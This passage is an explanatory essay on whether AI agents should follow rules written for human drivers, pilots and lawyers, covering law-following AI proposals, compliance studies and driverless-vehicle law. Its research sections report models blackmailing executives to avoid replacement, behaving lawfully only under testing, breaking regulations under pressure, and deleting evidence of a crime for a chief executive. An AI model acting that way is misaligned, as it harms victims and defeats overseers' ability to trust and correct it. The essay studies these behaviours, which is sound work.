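# Should autonomous AI agents follow the rules written for human operators?

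## What rules for human operators take for granted

Traffic codes, the rules of the air and professional conduct codes govern work in which a mistake can hurt other people. They were written for human operators, such as drivers, pilots and lawyers. AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to carry out a task, now do some of the same work on roads, in the air and on computers, so lawmakers have to decide whether the existing rules apply to them, and in what form.

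Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The lanes on both sides are full, so the car can make room only by rolling over the stop line into the junction. Encounters like this happen. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, announced that it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, as Moon reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

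Whether a human driver may cross that red light to make way for an emergency vehicle depends on the place. In *Be Blue Light Aware*, England's South East Coast Ambulance Service warns motorists that jumping a red light to make space is illegal and risks prosecution. Obstructing an emergency vehicle is also an offence in England, but under rule 219 of the Highway Code drivers should let it pass "while complying with all traffic signs". The London Ambulance Service's *Advice on what to do as a motorist* also tells drivers to stay behind the line and says the crew will wait for a safe gap. A driver who crosses anyway could face a £100 penalty and three points on the licence, according to the motoring organisation RAC. In Queensland, a driver may go through the red light, or even onto the wrong side of the road, to get out of the way if it is safe, according to the Queensland Government's *Emergency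 vehicles on road*.

Lawmakers have four broad options for the driverless car. They could apply the same rules, so that the car waits at the red light in England but may cross in Queensland once its software has judged the crossing safe. They could adapt the rules, keeping the human rule but allowing AI agents substitutes, exemptions or exceptions. England, for instance, might keep its red-light rule but let a driverless car creep forward for an ambulance when its sensors show an empty junction. Lawmakers could also write a separate code for AI agents in the same role, perhaps one that lets an ambulance crew order the car forward by radio. Finally, they could set an outcome standard, which requires a result and leaves the manoeuvre to the developer. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) quotes a proposal close to an outcome standard from a 2020 report for the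 European Commission, under which automated vehicles should reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users, measured against a benchmark based on conventional driving.

### Cars, drones and software

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, might be a mapped part of one city, or dry weather. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation in levels. At levels 1 and 2, a person watches the road and is responsible for the driving. From level 3 upwards, the system drives, though at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. The best-known vehicles without any driver are robotaxis, such as those of the US company Waymo. Their operational design domain can shrink as well as grow. Hogan reports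 in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo then suspended interstate driving across the country, and the fleet went back to mostly local roads and minor state highways. The recall, which Waymo handled with a software update, concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

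A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Often a person on the ground steers it by remote control, and then it is only a tool. It becomes an AI agent when software chooses the path and flies it. Drones raise harder legal questions when they fly beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground watches them directly. A pilot on board an aircraft has a duty to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. When a drone is out of sight, nobody can do this by eye, so it needs sensors and software to do it, which engineers call detect and avoid.

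A typical software agent is a language model, a system that produces text and computer code, with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a firm's files. A person sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. For example, it may look up past cases, draft a contract and send the draft to the other side. A lawyer who did this would have to follow a professional conduct code, with duties such as competence and confidentiality, and would answer to a body that can disbar lawyers.

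### Precise rules and open words

Some rules for human operators govern conduct, such as stopping at a red light, giving way or keeping a client's secrets. Others require operators to carry equipment or follow a procedure, such as setting out a warning triangle after a breakdown or checking the mirror before changing lanes. Licensing rules determine who may do the work at all, through a driving test, a pilot's certificate or admission to the bar. A driverless truck can stop at a red light much as a person does, but it cannot walk back along the road with a triangle, and no examiner can test its eyesight. Lawmakers therefore don't have to treat every rule in a code the same way. They could keep the red-light rule, accept a substitute for the triangle and replace the driving test with a separate approval process.

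Conduct rules also vary in how much they leave open. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a precise rule, because anyone who knows the car's speed can tell whether the driver broke it. A duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard, and to apply it a judge has to look at the road, the weather and the traffic. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers set the content before people act or someone judging their conduct sets it afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, since a long and intricate rule can still settle everything in advance. A fixed limit prohibits some harmless driving on empty roads and allows some dangerous driving in fog. A standard can fit both cases, but the driver learns only later what speed was allowed.

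Timing matters for AI agents because a car's software, for example, must choose a speed before anyone can review the choice. Whoever writes or trains the software must therefore do in advance some of the work that the drafters of a legal standard left to a court.

Standards depend on open-textured terms, words such as "reasonable" or "due care" that take judgment to apply. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase "open texture" for the possibility of vagueness that remains in any statement about the world, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to the language of legal rules. Even a word that looks settled can become unclear when circumstances change; "driver" gave courts little trouble while every car had one. Defining a term doesn't always remove the need for judgment. Under the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, as Reed and colleagues explain, a person drives without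 due care when the driving falls below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver". Driving is dangerous when it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The definitions include no measure for telling "below" from "far below".

Montana once tried to regulate highway speed without a number, forbidding any speed greater than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". In March 1996 a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road with hardly any traffic, and ticketed him. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but did not say what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name one either when the judges asked, and conceded that the answer would ultimately depend on the discretion of an officer, one of about 190 on the road.

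In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held that the state's speed provision was too vague to support a criminal penalty. The statute listed factors such as traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the width of the road and the view ahead, without specifying how much each should count. The court added that determining a proper speed would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which the average driver is not qualified to do. Software can make that calculation, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable.

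Montana's current speed law combines numerical limits with a duty that requires judgment. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023), the general daytime limit on public highways other than interstates is 70 miles per hour, and daytime starts half an hour before sunrise. Drivers may exceed the limit by 10 miles per hour to overtake on a two-lane road in a designated passing zone. They must also slow to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road. A programmer could copy the numbers almost directly into code, but someone would first have to decide what "reasonable and prudent" means before the duty to slow down could be coded.

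### What a speed limit leaves unwritten

Even a rule as precise as a speed limit depends on unstated assumptions. The people who wrote speed limits could count on a driver with eyes and hands, some common sense, a personal licence and a fear of punishment, and on police who overlook small breaches. None of this can be taken for granted with a driverless car.

Human drivers read the speed limit from a sign and keep to it by using the pedal and occasionally glancing at the speedometer. Nobody can hold an exact speed that way, which is one justification for the few miles per hour of leeway that drivers usually get. This justification is weaker for a driverless car, which can take the limit from a stored map and measure its own speed continuously. It still applies to some extent, because machines overshoot too. *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, describes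 an experiment in which hills pushed a car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

Other traffic rules allow for the limits of human eyesight. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*, the Princeton transport researcher Alain Kornhauser says that stop signs make sure people have the chance to look both ways. He asks why a car should have to stop completely when its cameras, radars and laser scanners can check every direction in a twentieth of a second.

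Drivers use common sense to judge when the speed limit is a poor guide. The Highway Code describes the limit as an absolute maximum that may be unsafe in some conditions, and Reed and colleagues point out that a car driving at the limit in bad weather could still be driving without due care. Drivers also exceed the limit. Around 2015, the car-parts maker Delphi sent a prototype automated Audi from San Francisco to New York. It kept to every speed limit, even where that held up traffic, and other drivers made rude gestures at the engineers on board. Kornhauser attributes this to the "wink" that comes with American speed limits: the posted limit may be 55, but everyone knows that 64 will be tolerated. A developer has to choose one of the two speeds, and choosing 64 would put an intention to break the law in writing.

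Speeding penalties are personal because drivers fear losing their licences. Points add up on a driver's record, and the driver may slow down to avoid more. Software has no such record to protect and no fear of a fine. A human speeds in the moment, out of haste or inattention, while in a driverless fleet an engineer may decide months earlier how far every car may exceed the limit. If the stored map lists too high a limit for a street, every car that relies on it will speed there until someone corrects the map. A fine can still reach the company, which may treat it as a business expense.

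Speeding is simple to prove where it is a strict liability offence, because a prosecutor has to show only how fast the car went and where, not the driver's state of mind. Reed and colleagues contrast this with offences such as driving without due care, which presuppose a human who makes decisions and for which a court may need proof of intention or recklessness. If nobody was driving, it is hard to see whose intention a court would examine.

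Rules for human drivers also assume that most small breaches will go unpunished, because no officer sees them or the officer who does gives a warning. An English driver who edges over the line to let an ambulance pass has committed an offence but may well face no penalty. A driverless car, however, records its location, speed, acceleration and braking, so a prosecutor could find every moment it spent above the speed limit, even if nobody saw it. The authorities would have to decide whether to bring a charge for each one and whether the courts could cope.

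Anyone who automates the enforcement of a rule has to decide what counts as one breach. In one experiment, US researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue the speeding tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to guess whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. An officer with a radar gun rarely faces that question, because the officer takes one reading and writes one ticket.

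Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), from the same group, went further in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. They warn against perfectly enforcing laws that came with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one of these should deliberately keep human judgment, and even some inefficiency, in the others. They were writing about automated policing, but a car that logs its own speed already does much of the surveillance. Discretion also lets an officer wave one driver on and ticket the next for the same speed, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation could make such decisions more consistent and less biased.

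## The arguments for and against one set of rules

The simplest way to govern AI agents is to apply the rules that already bind people in the same role. One argument for doing so is that firms could otherwise shed legal duties by replacing staff with programs. A debt collector who may not threaten debtors, for example, should not be able to escape the ban by having software send the threats. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, find a similar idea in the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order and can be personally liable for obeying it. However, the fact that a firm delegated the work does not by itself settle what the software must do, because a court could hold the firm responsible for the threats without placing any duty on the software.

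Existing rules also have democratic authority, because legislatures passed them and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. If AI agents did not have to follow these rules, developers, a small and unrepresentative group, would choose more of the limits themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had tuned to show a wider range of people. In early 2024, it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into the product. But a rule's authority may not extend to every new case. For example, the legislators who required a full stop at stop signs never voted on whether driverless cars should stop too.

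Shared rules also help people predict each other's behavior. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because drivers normally stop there, and a buyer who receives an offer by email relies on the law against fraud. If people and programs follow the same rules, neither the pedestrian nor the buyer needs to know which they are dealing with. But people predict from habit as well as from the written law, so a car that keeps strictly to the speed limit can surprise the drivers behind it.

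### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They define an AI agent narrowly, as a system that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. This excludes the physical work of cars and drones, and no system met the definition when they wrote. They use this definition to motivate their argument and expect that a statute would need a less demanding one.

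O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about what they call an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this serves the user and the risk is worth it. In one of their scenarios, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill a senator. The agents hack the senator's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could go to prison for obeying it. The threat of prison doesn't deter software, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse such orders.

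Current law does not impose duties on software, so *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that telling an AI agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to. The paper proposes a new legal status, the "legal actor", for entities that have duties and can take actions that count in law as their own, but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. On this view, an AI agent qualifies for duties because it can work out what the law requires and adjust its behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, although nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

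Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read the statute itself, look up cases and apply both to new facts, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose training agents to obey the law in general. They compare this with corporate law, under which a state grants a charter only for lawful purposes and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. In early 2025 OpenAI had already instructed its models to comply with applicable laws in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that legal compliance is not among the "hard constraints", or absolute limits, in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

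O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) rather than covering every law, and they care much more about murder than about jaywalking. They also leave open how strictly an agent should obey. Perhaps it should sometimes be allowed to take actions that may turn out to be illegal, since people often have to act without being sure what the law requires, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. In unclear cases, the agent might predict how a court would rule, as long as the prediction does not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

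The case for law-following AI is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits, which makes punishment after the fact a weak deterrent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that the US Congress could refuse to fund such agents until the government shows that they follow the law. They take no firm position on agents run by private firms. Law-following AI is thus a narrower idea than one set of rules for humans and AI agents. It would stop a police department's software from searching someone's computer without a warrant, but it does not settle whether a robotaxi must come to a full stop at an empty junction.

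Many offences require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts cannot observe intent in people either and have to infer it from evidence. For an AI agent, the evidence could include the user's instructions, the developer's training methods and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A court might presume that an agent knows any information it received for the task. Research on the internal workings of models may eventually provide more evidence.

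If none of this works, lawmakers could drop the mental element for AI agents. A person commits the offence of deceptive business practice only if they make a false statement knowingly or recklessly. An AI agent could commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This offence would be workable, but agents and people would no longer be following the same rule.

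### Objections and replies

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. Spanish law already recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners. They have their own tax numbers and assets, and courts can fine them in their own name. UK authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly. An AI agent could likewise have a separate pot of money to pay fines and damages, and a regulator could require approval before anyone used the agent.

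The technical worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during testing and differently afterwards. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments by Anthropic in which models from several developers worked in simulated companies. Some blackmailed executives to avoid being replaced, and explicit instructions not to do so reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. The best reply is that an agent could fake obedience to any rules, including rules written specially for AI. The worry is therefore not a reason for lawmakers to prefer separate rules, but it is a reason to keep testing agents after approval and to be able to withdraw them, as Hernandez Delgado also recommends.

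Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to judge what a law is for, which takes the same kind of moral judgment developers hoped to avoid by relying on law. Supporters can answer that interpreting a statute is a narrower task than deciding what is good, because the agent has a text and earlier cases to work from and a court can correct it. But this argument concerns legitimacy and does not show that training a model to obey the law is easier than training it to have good values. Hernandez Delgado is right that *Law-Following AI* offers no technical reason to think it is.

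More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the University of Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a recurring concern that treating software as a legal actor would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Under the proposal, the agent's duties would be added to the developer's. Replacing the developer's duties would be a serious flaw, but the developer would still have a duty to build an agent that follows the law, and victims could still sue.

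Other participants thought duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require giving the AI agent a lawyer and a chance to appeal. The workshop proceedings concede that agents would need some such rights, though far fewer than most legal persons have.

The participants also disagreed about whether private firms need the proposal. Some expected lawsuits to give companies enough reason to control their agents. Sceptics replied that insurers would often pay the damages, and that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies much more secure. Few disputed that lawsuits would restrain government AI agents less than they restrain human officials.

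An agent could also break one law while trying to uphold another. If it has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman, which could be unlawful discrimination. Developers can test for this by sending the agent pairs of requests that differ only in the sex of the user.

When O'Keefe published an earlier version of the idea online in 2022, critics objected that laws are written for the technology of their time. For example, an AI system building something in space might follow fire regulations even though there is no oxygen to feed a fire. If someone invented a way to copy a human mind into a computer, it would be legally unclear whether using it was medical treatment or murder. The reply is that lawmakers can choose which laws an agent must follow, and that an agent facing a serious legal doubt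 can stop and ask, so that people can change the law. This works well when the agent has time to wait, but a car that meets an unexpected obstacle at 60 miles per hour doesn't have that time.

Some laws are also badly written, or so broad that they are tolerable only because the police rarely enforce them. O'Keefe answered that most people would still rather live among agents that follow the law than among agents that ignore it. That may be true, but an agent could also follow most laws strictly and be officially exempt from the bad ones.

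A more philosophical objection is that an AI system with good goals does not need laws, since it would already do what sensible laws require. But an agent without good goals of its own can still serve its user faithfully, and legal limits matter most when that user wants something harmful.

### Equal treatment and human limits

The law professor Ryan Abbott makes a broader case for equal treatment in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Under Abbott's principle of "AI legal neutrality", the law should not discriminate between the behaviour of people and AI systems doing the same task. The purpose is to benefit people, and Abbott does not argue that machines deserve rights.

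Someone hit by a human driver usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. The manufacturer of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Abbott worries that this difference could discourage companies from selling machines that are safer than the people they replace. He would also judge a system's conduct by the negligence standard if its manufacturer can show that the system is safer than a reasonable person. Once such machines became the norm, courts could instead ask whether a human driver was as careful as a reasonable machine.

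Treating people and machines equally can require different wording for each. An American employer pays payroll tax on a cashier's wages but not on a self-service checkout, so the tax favours machines even though it never mentions them. Abbott wants to change the tax to remove this advantage. Abbott's principle therefore differs slightly from applying the same rules to both, because it concerns how a rule affects people and machines that do the same work rather than whether the wording is identical.

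The main argument against identical wording is that many rules are calibrated to human abilities. The Highway Code gives 96 metres as the typical stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. The car travels 21 of those metres before the driver brakes, which corresponds to a reaction time of about two thirds of a second. A car whose computer reacted in a tenth of a second would travel only about 3 metres before braking, so a following distance that allows for human reactions may be longer than it needs. But the car would still need the other 75 metres to stop, and any human driver behind it would need the usual time to react if it braked hard. A lawmaker therefore could not simply subtract the human reaction time from the rule.

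According to the workshop proceedings, comparing AI agents with reasonable people may also set the bar too low, because machines can and should do better than people at many tasks. One proposal in the proceedings would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles, existing driverless cars cause two, and each group drives half the miles. The combined rate is three. A new driverless car that causes 3.5 injuries per million miles would be safer than the average human driver but would still fail the test. As safer machines take over more of the driving, the combined rate falls and the test becomes harder to pass.

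How strict a rule is in practice also depends on how loosely it is enforced, and not only for speed limits. The workshop proceedings give data protection as an example. If regulators monitored every website automatically instead of picking a few cases, rarely enforced provisions of EU law could start to restrict conduct that legislators never meant to restrict. Supporters of the same rules for humans and agents can reply that a rule nobody wants fully enforced is a bad rule, and that lawmakers should correct it for everyone. That would be the cleanest solution, but legislatures are slow.

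The calibration argument is most convincing for rules with numbers and fixed procedures, such as following distances and compulsory stops. It is weak against the bans on fraud and murder, because nobody set those rules to suit human reaction times. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar distinction when they put core criminal law first.

### How well AI agents obey the law

These arguments matter less if AI agents ignore the rules that apply to them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether language models obey the law when they have a reason not to.

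In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant had to choose a supplier of printer toner, and an environmental regulation applied to purchases over $1,000. Suppliers with an environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others and took longer to deliver. When the prompt said the regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time.

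The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, equal to what the company would save by buying from the cheapest supplier. Seven models complied less often. Most of the drops were small, which is weak evidence with at most 25 usable runs per condition. But Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and it returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. Software has no money to lose, but the size of the company's fine still changed what the model did. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who found that parents picked up their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

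Pressure from coworkers had a larger effect. For these tests, Okamoto and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, which mentioned the regulation without ordering the assistant to comply. When the prompt also mentioned the small fine and an employee said that the purchase was urgent, every model's compliance fell to 9% or lower. When the researchers then told the models to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, only one of the twelve went back to full compliance. The models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations, so ignorance of the rule explains few of them.

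Average compliance on the basic tests, which involved no such pressure, ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Those averages understate how well the models followed the rules, because some prompts said that using a certified supplier was not mandatory.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested whether AI agents would help cover up a much more serious crime. An agent monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive in the basement, then sent messages asking for help, trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the agent that the employee had been dealt with permanently and asked it to delete the messages. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of sixteen models. Twelve models deleted evidence at least once, and seven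 of these did so every time. The other four never did, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. The study used a single, extreme scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Even so, the differences between the models show that developers can train a model to refuse such an order.

An agent can also break the law when nobody has asked it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless requests that they could carry out either legally or illegally under EU law, in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. The models acted legally in only about 38% to 55% of scored runs. Giving one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of the relevant laws made little difference. The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because in one category the models used the necessary tool in only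 about 30% of runs and the rest were discarded.

Models do much better when a request is openly illegal. Hernandez Delgado describes a study in which researchers asked eight models to help violate the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. Models seem to be better at recognising a crime in a request than at following a routine regulation when a colleague is in a hurry.

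Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the percentages may already be out of date. They also lack a human comparison. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends testing people and AI systems on comparable tasks, but none of the three experiments with agents did so. The results therefore don't show whether a purchasing clerk with an impatient manager would also have bought the cheaper toner.

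## Who is bound when a vehicle has no driver

Most traffic rules apply to "the driver", who must stop at red lights, signal before turning and stay at the scene after a crash. When software drives and the front seats are empty, it is unclear whom these rules bind. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but let it go because they could not write a ticket without a human driver. California has since created a notice that police can issue to the company instead. Even so, *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes human drivers and driverless cars as existing in "two different legal realities".

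Some lawmakers have named a new driver, either the person who starts the trip, the software or the company that owns it. Others have named no driver and divided the driver's duties among several people and firms. This choice determines who must pay a fine, maintain the brakes, answer the police and call an ambulance.

### The treaty requirement for a driver

Many national traffic codes are based on the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which was agreed in Vienna and has been in force since 1977. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the convention defines a driver as a person. The driver must be fit to drive, know how to drive and be able to control the vehicle at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 allows driver-assistance systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off, but it still assumes that there is a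 driver.

Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that meets two conditions (UK government, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis*, 2021). The system must comply with domestic and international technical regulations for vehicles, and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate. The UK government explained in an accompanying memorandum (2021) that this lets countries allow automated driving while still regulating its safety.

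The article doesn't name anyone as the driver. It treats one requirement as met and leaves each country to decide who must stop after a collision or carry a permit. The amendment's definition of an automated driving system also covers only driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to traffic and, in the wording published by the United Nations, "planning and signalling for manoeuvres". The definition doesn't cover what happens once the vehicle has stopped.

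Article 34 bis also has no effect outside the territory where the relevant domestic rules apply. A driverless van that complies with German law can lawfully drive to the Austrian border, but it must also comply with Austrian law to continue. The United States and Japan never joined the Vienna convention. They belong to the older Geneva convention of 1949, which has its own driver requirement that Article 34 bis does not change.

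A new treaty could cover both groups of countries by setting separate rules for automated vehicles. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which looks after the two conventions, set up a group of experts to draft a legal instrument on the use of these vehicles in traffic. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) planned an initial set of legal provisions for May 2023, though it noted that the date could slip.

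The group's schedule slipped. According to UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninth session* (2024), the experts had gone through both conventions line by line, but in December 2024 they still had to discuss the term "Driver", the role people have while the software drives, and traffic rules written as requirements on the driver. Under UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-seventh Session* (2024), the parent committee was then to consider giving the group until June 2027.

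UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026) reports that Japan, Switzerland and the United States jointly chair a new informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic. Two of the three are outside the Vienna convention, so the group could in principle bridge the two treaties. But in early 2026 separate treaty rules were still only planned, and any text would have to fit national laws, which already differ on who or what takes the driver's place.

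Governments have moved faster on rules for the vehicles themselves. In June 2026, another UNECE body agreed on international safety rules for automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2026), expects them to take effect around January 2027. These rules bind manufacturers. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the system complies with traffic rules (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles after sale, and each vehicle must record safety data.

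The June rules therefore combine an outcome standard with a duty to build a car that can obey the traffic code. They make the manufacturer responsible for the design, but national law still determines who has committed the violation when an approved car makes an illegal turn.

### A new driver on paper

The first American laws on autonomous vehicles treated a person as the operator. A 2012 Florida law defined the operator as whoever caused the autonomous technology to engage, even if that person was not in the vehicle. This definition worked for a test engineer switching on a prototype, but it works badly for a robotaxi, because the person who taps "start ride" may be a passenger who has no driving licence and cannot reach the controls.

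Florida changed its law in 2019 and now treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. Michigan had done much the same in 2016. Michigan's law also treats the system as electronically performing every physical act required of a driver, so the lack of a person to perform those acts is not a violation.

Such laws resemble the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give software duties of its own, but their main effect is only to make trips without a human driver lawful. They do not give the program any money to pay a fine, so the state also needs a rule about who is responsible for violations. Under a 2018 executive order by Arizona's governor, the company that tests or operates a fully autonomous vehicle can receive the traffic ticket.

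A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system, rather than the system itself, as the operator for judging whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law, even if the owner is not on board. This gives the police someone to cite. The rule works well for a robotaxi company that owns both the cars and the software. It could work less well for a family that buys a driverless car, because the family may own the car's computer while the manufacturer keeps the rights to the program and updates it every month. If an update causes illegal turns, fining the family would punish people who could not have predicted or corrected the error.

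A model law that the US Uniform Law Commission drafted in 2019 avoids this problem. A company that wants its system on the road must declare itself the "automated driving provider", which makes it the legal driver whenever the system is driving. The provider can be the carmaker, the software developer or a fleet operator, as long as the state knows in advance which one it is.

All of these solutions let a state keep hundreds of provisions about "the driver" or "the operator" and change only the definition. This makes keeping the same rules attractive, but it is also a weakness, because the definition transfers every duty at once, including some that the new driver cannot carry out.

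### Germany and the technical supervisor

Germany has two regimes, depending on whether the car still needs a person to take over. If it does, then under a 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, the person who activates the automated driving system remains the driver, even while not steering. That person may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals or when something is obviously wrong.

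For vehicles that can drive without anyone ready to take over, a 2021 amendment divides the driver's work among the keeper, the manufacturer and a new role, the technical supervisor, instead of appointing a substitute driver. The keeper is the person or firm that runs the vehicle at its own expense, often but not always the owner.

The technical supervisor must be a human but is not inside the vehicle. If the vehicle cannot resolve a situation within the rules, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. The supervisor must also be able to switch the system off. If the vehicle stops because of a fault, the supervisor must contact the people on board and take steps to keep traffic safe. The supervisor does not have to watch every vehicle constantly and never steers, so the role is closer to a railway controller's than a remote driver's.

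The keeper must maintain the vehicle, ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and arrange for compliance with traffic rules that do not concern driving itself. The manufacturer must show the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the vehicles, that the system can follow the rules of driving on its own. The vehicle may then run only in an area that the relevant German state's authorities have approved.

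This division matches duties to abilities better than a single definition does. A supervisor can telephone a stranded passenger and the manufacturer can repair the code, but neither can do the other's task. However, the division may leave no one in particular responsible for an ordinary driving offence.

### Britain's self-driving entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, also divides the duties, but it requires one company to accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the vehicle may drive itself. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity, and it will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The government must also authorise the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

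On some journeys, a person called the user-in-charge sits where they could control the car and must take over if the system issues a request to do so. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, including for speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving. This immunity ends if the system issues a request and the time allowed for taking over runs out. The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

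Other journeys, such as those in a robotaxi, have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator then has to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as a breakdown, and everyone on board is just a passenger. The operator and the self-driving entity may be the same company or different ones. For example, a bus company could hold the operator's licence for shuttles that use another company's software.

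Under the Act, the regulator can investigate and sanction the self-driving entity if the vehicle does something that would have been an offence had an individual been in control. The software itself is not treated as a person who can commit an offence. Britain's traffic code therefore still defines good driving, while a different body of law, adapted for self-driving vehicles, determines who is responsible for a breach and what happens afterwards.

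### An illegal turn with a sleeping passenger

Suppose a passenger is asleep in the back of a robotaxi when the car turns left where a sign forbids it. Nobody is hurt, and no human approved the turn.

In Texas, the company that owns the driving system is the operator, so the company, not the passenger, has broken the rule and can receive the ticket. Under Florida's 2012 definition, the police could have argued that the passenger was the operator because they had started the trip.

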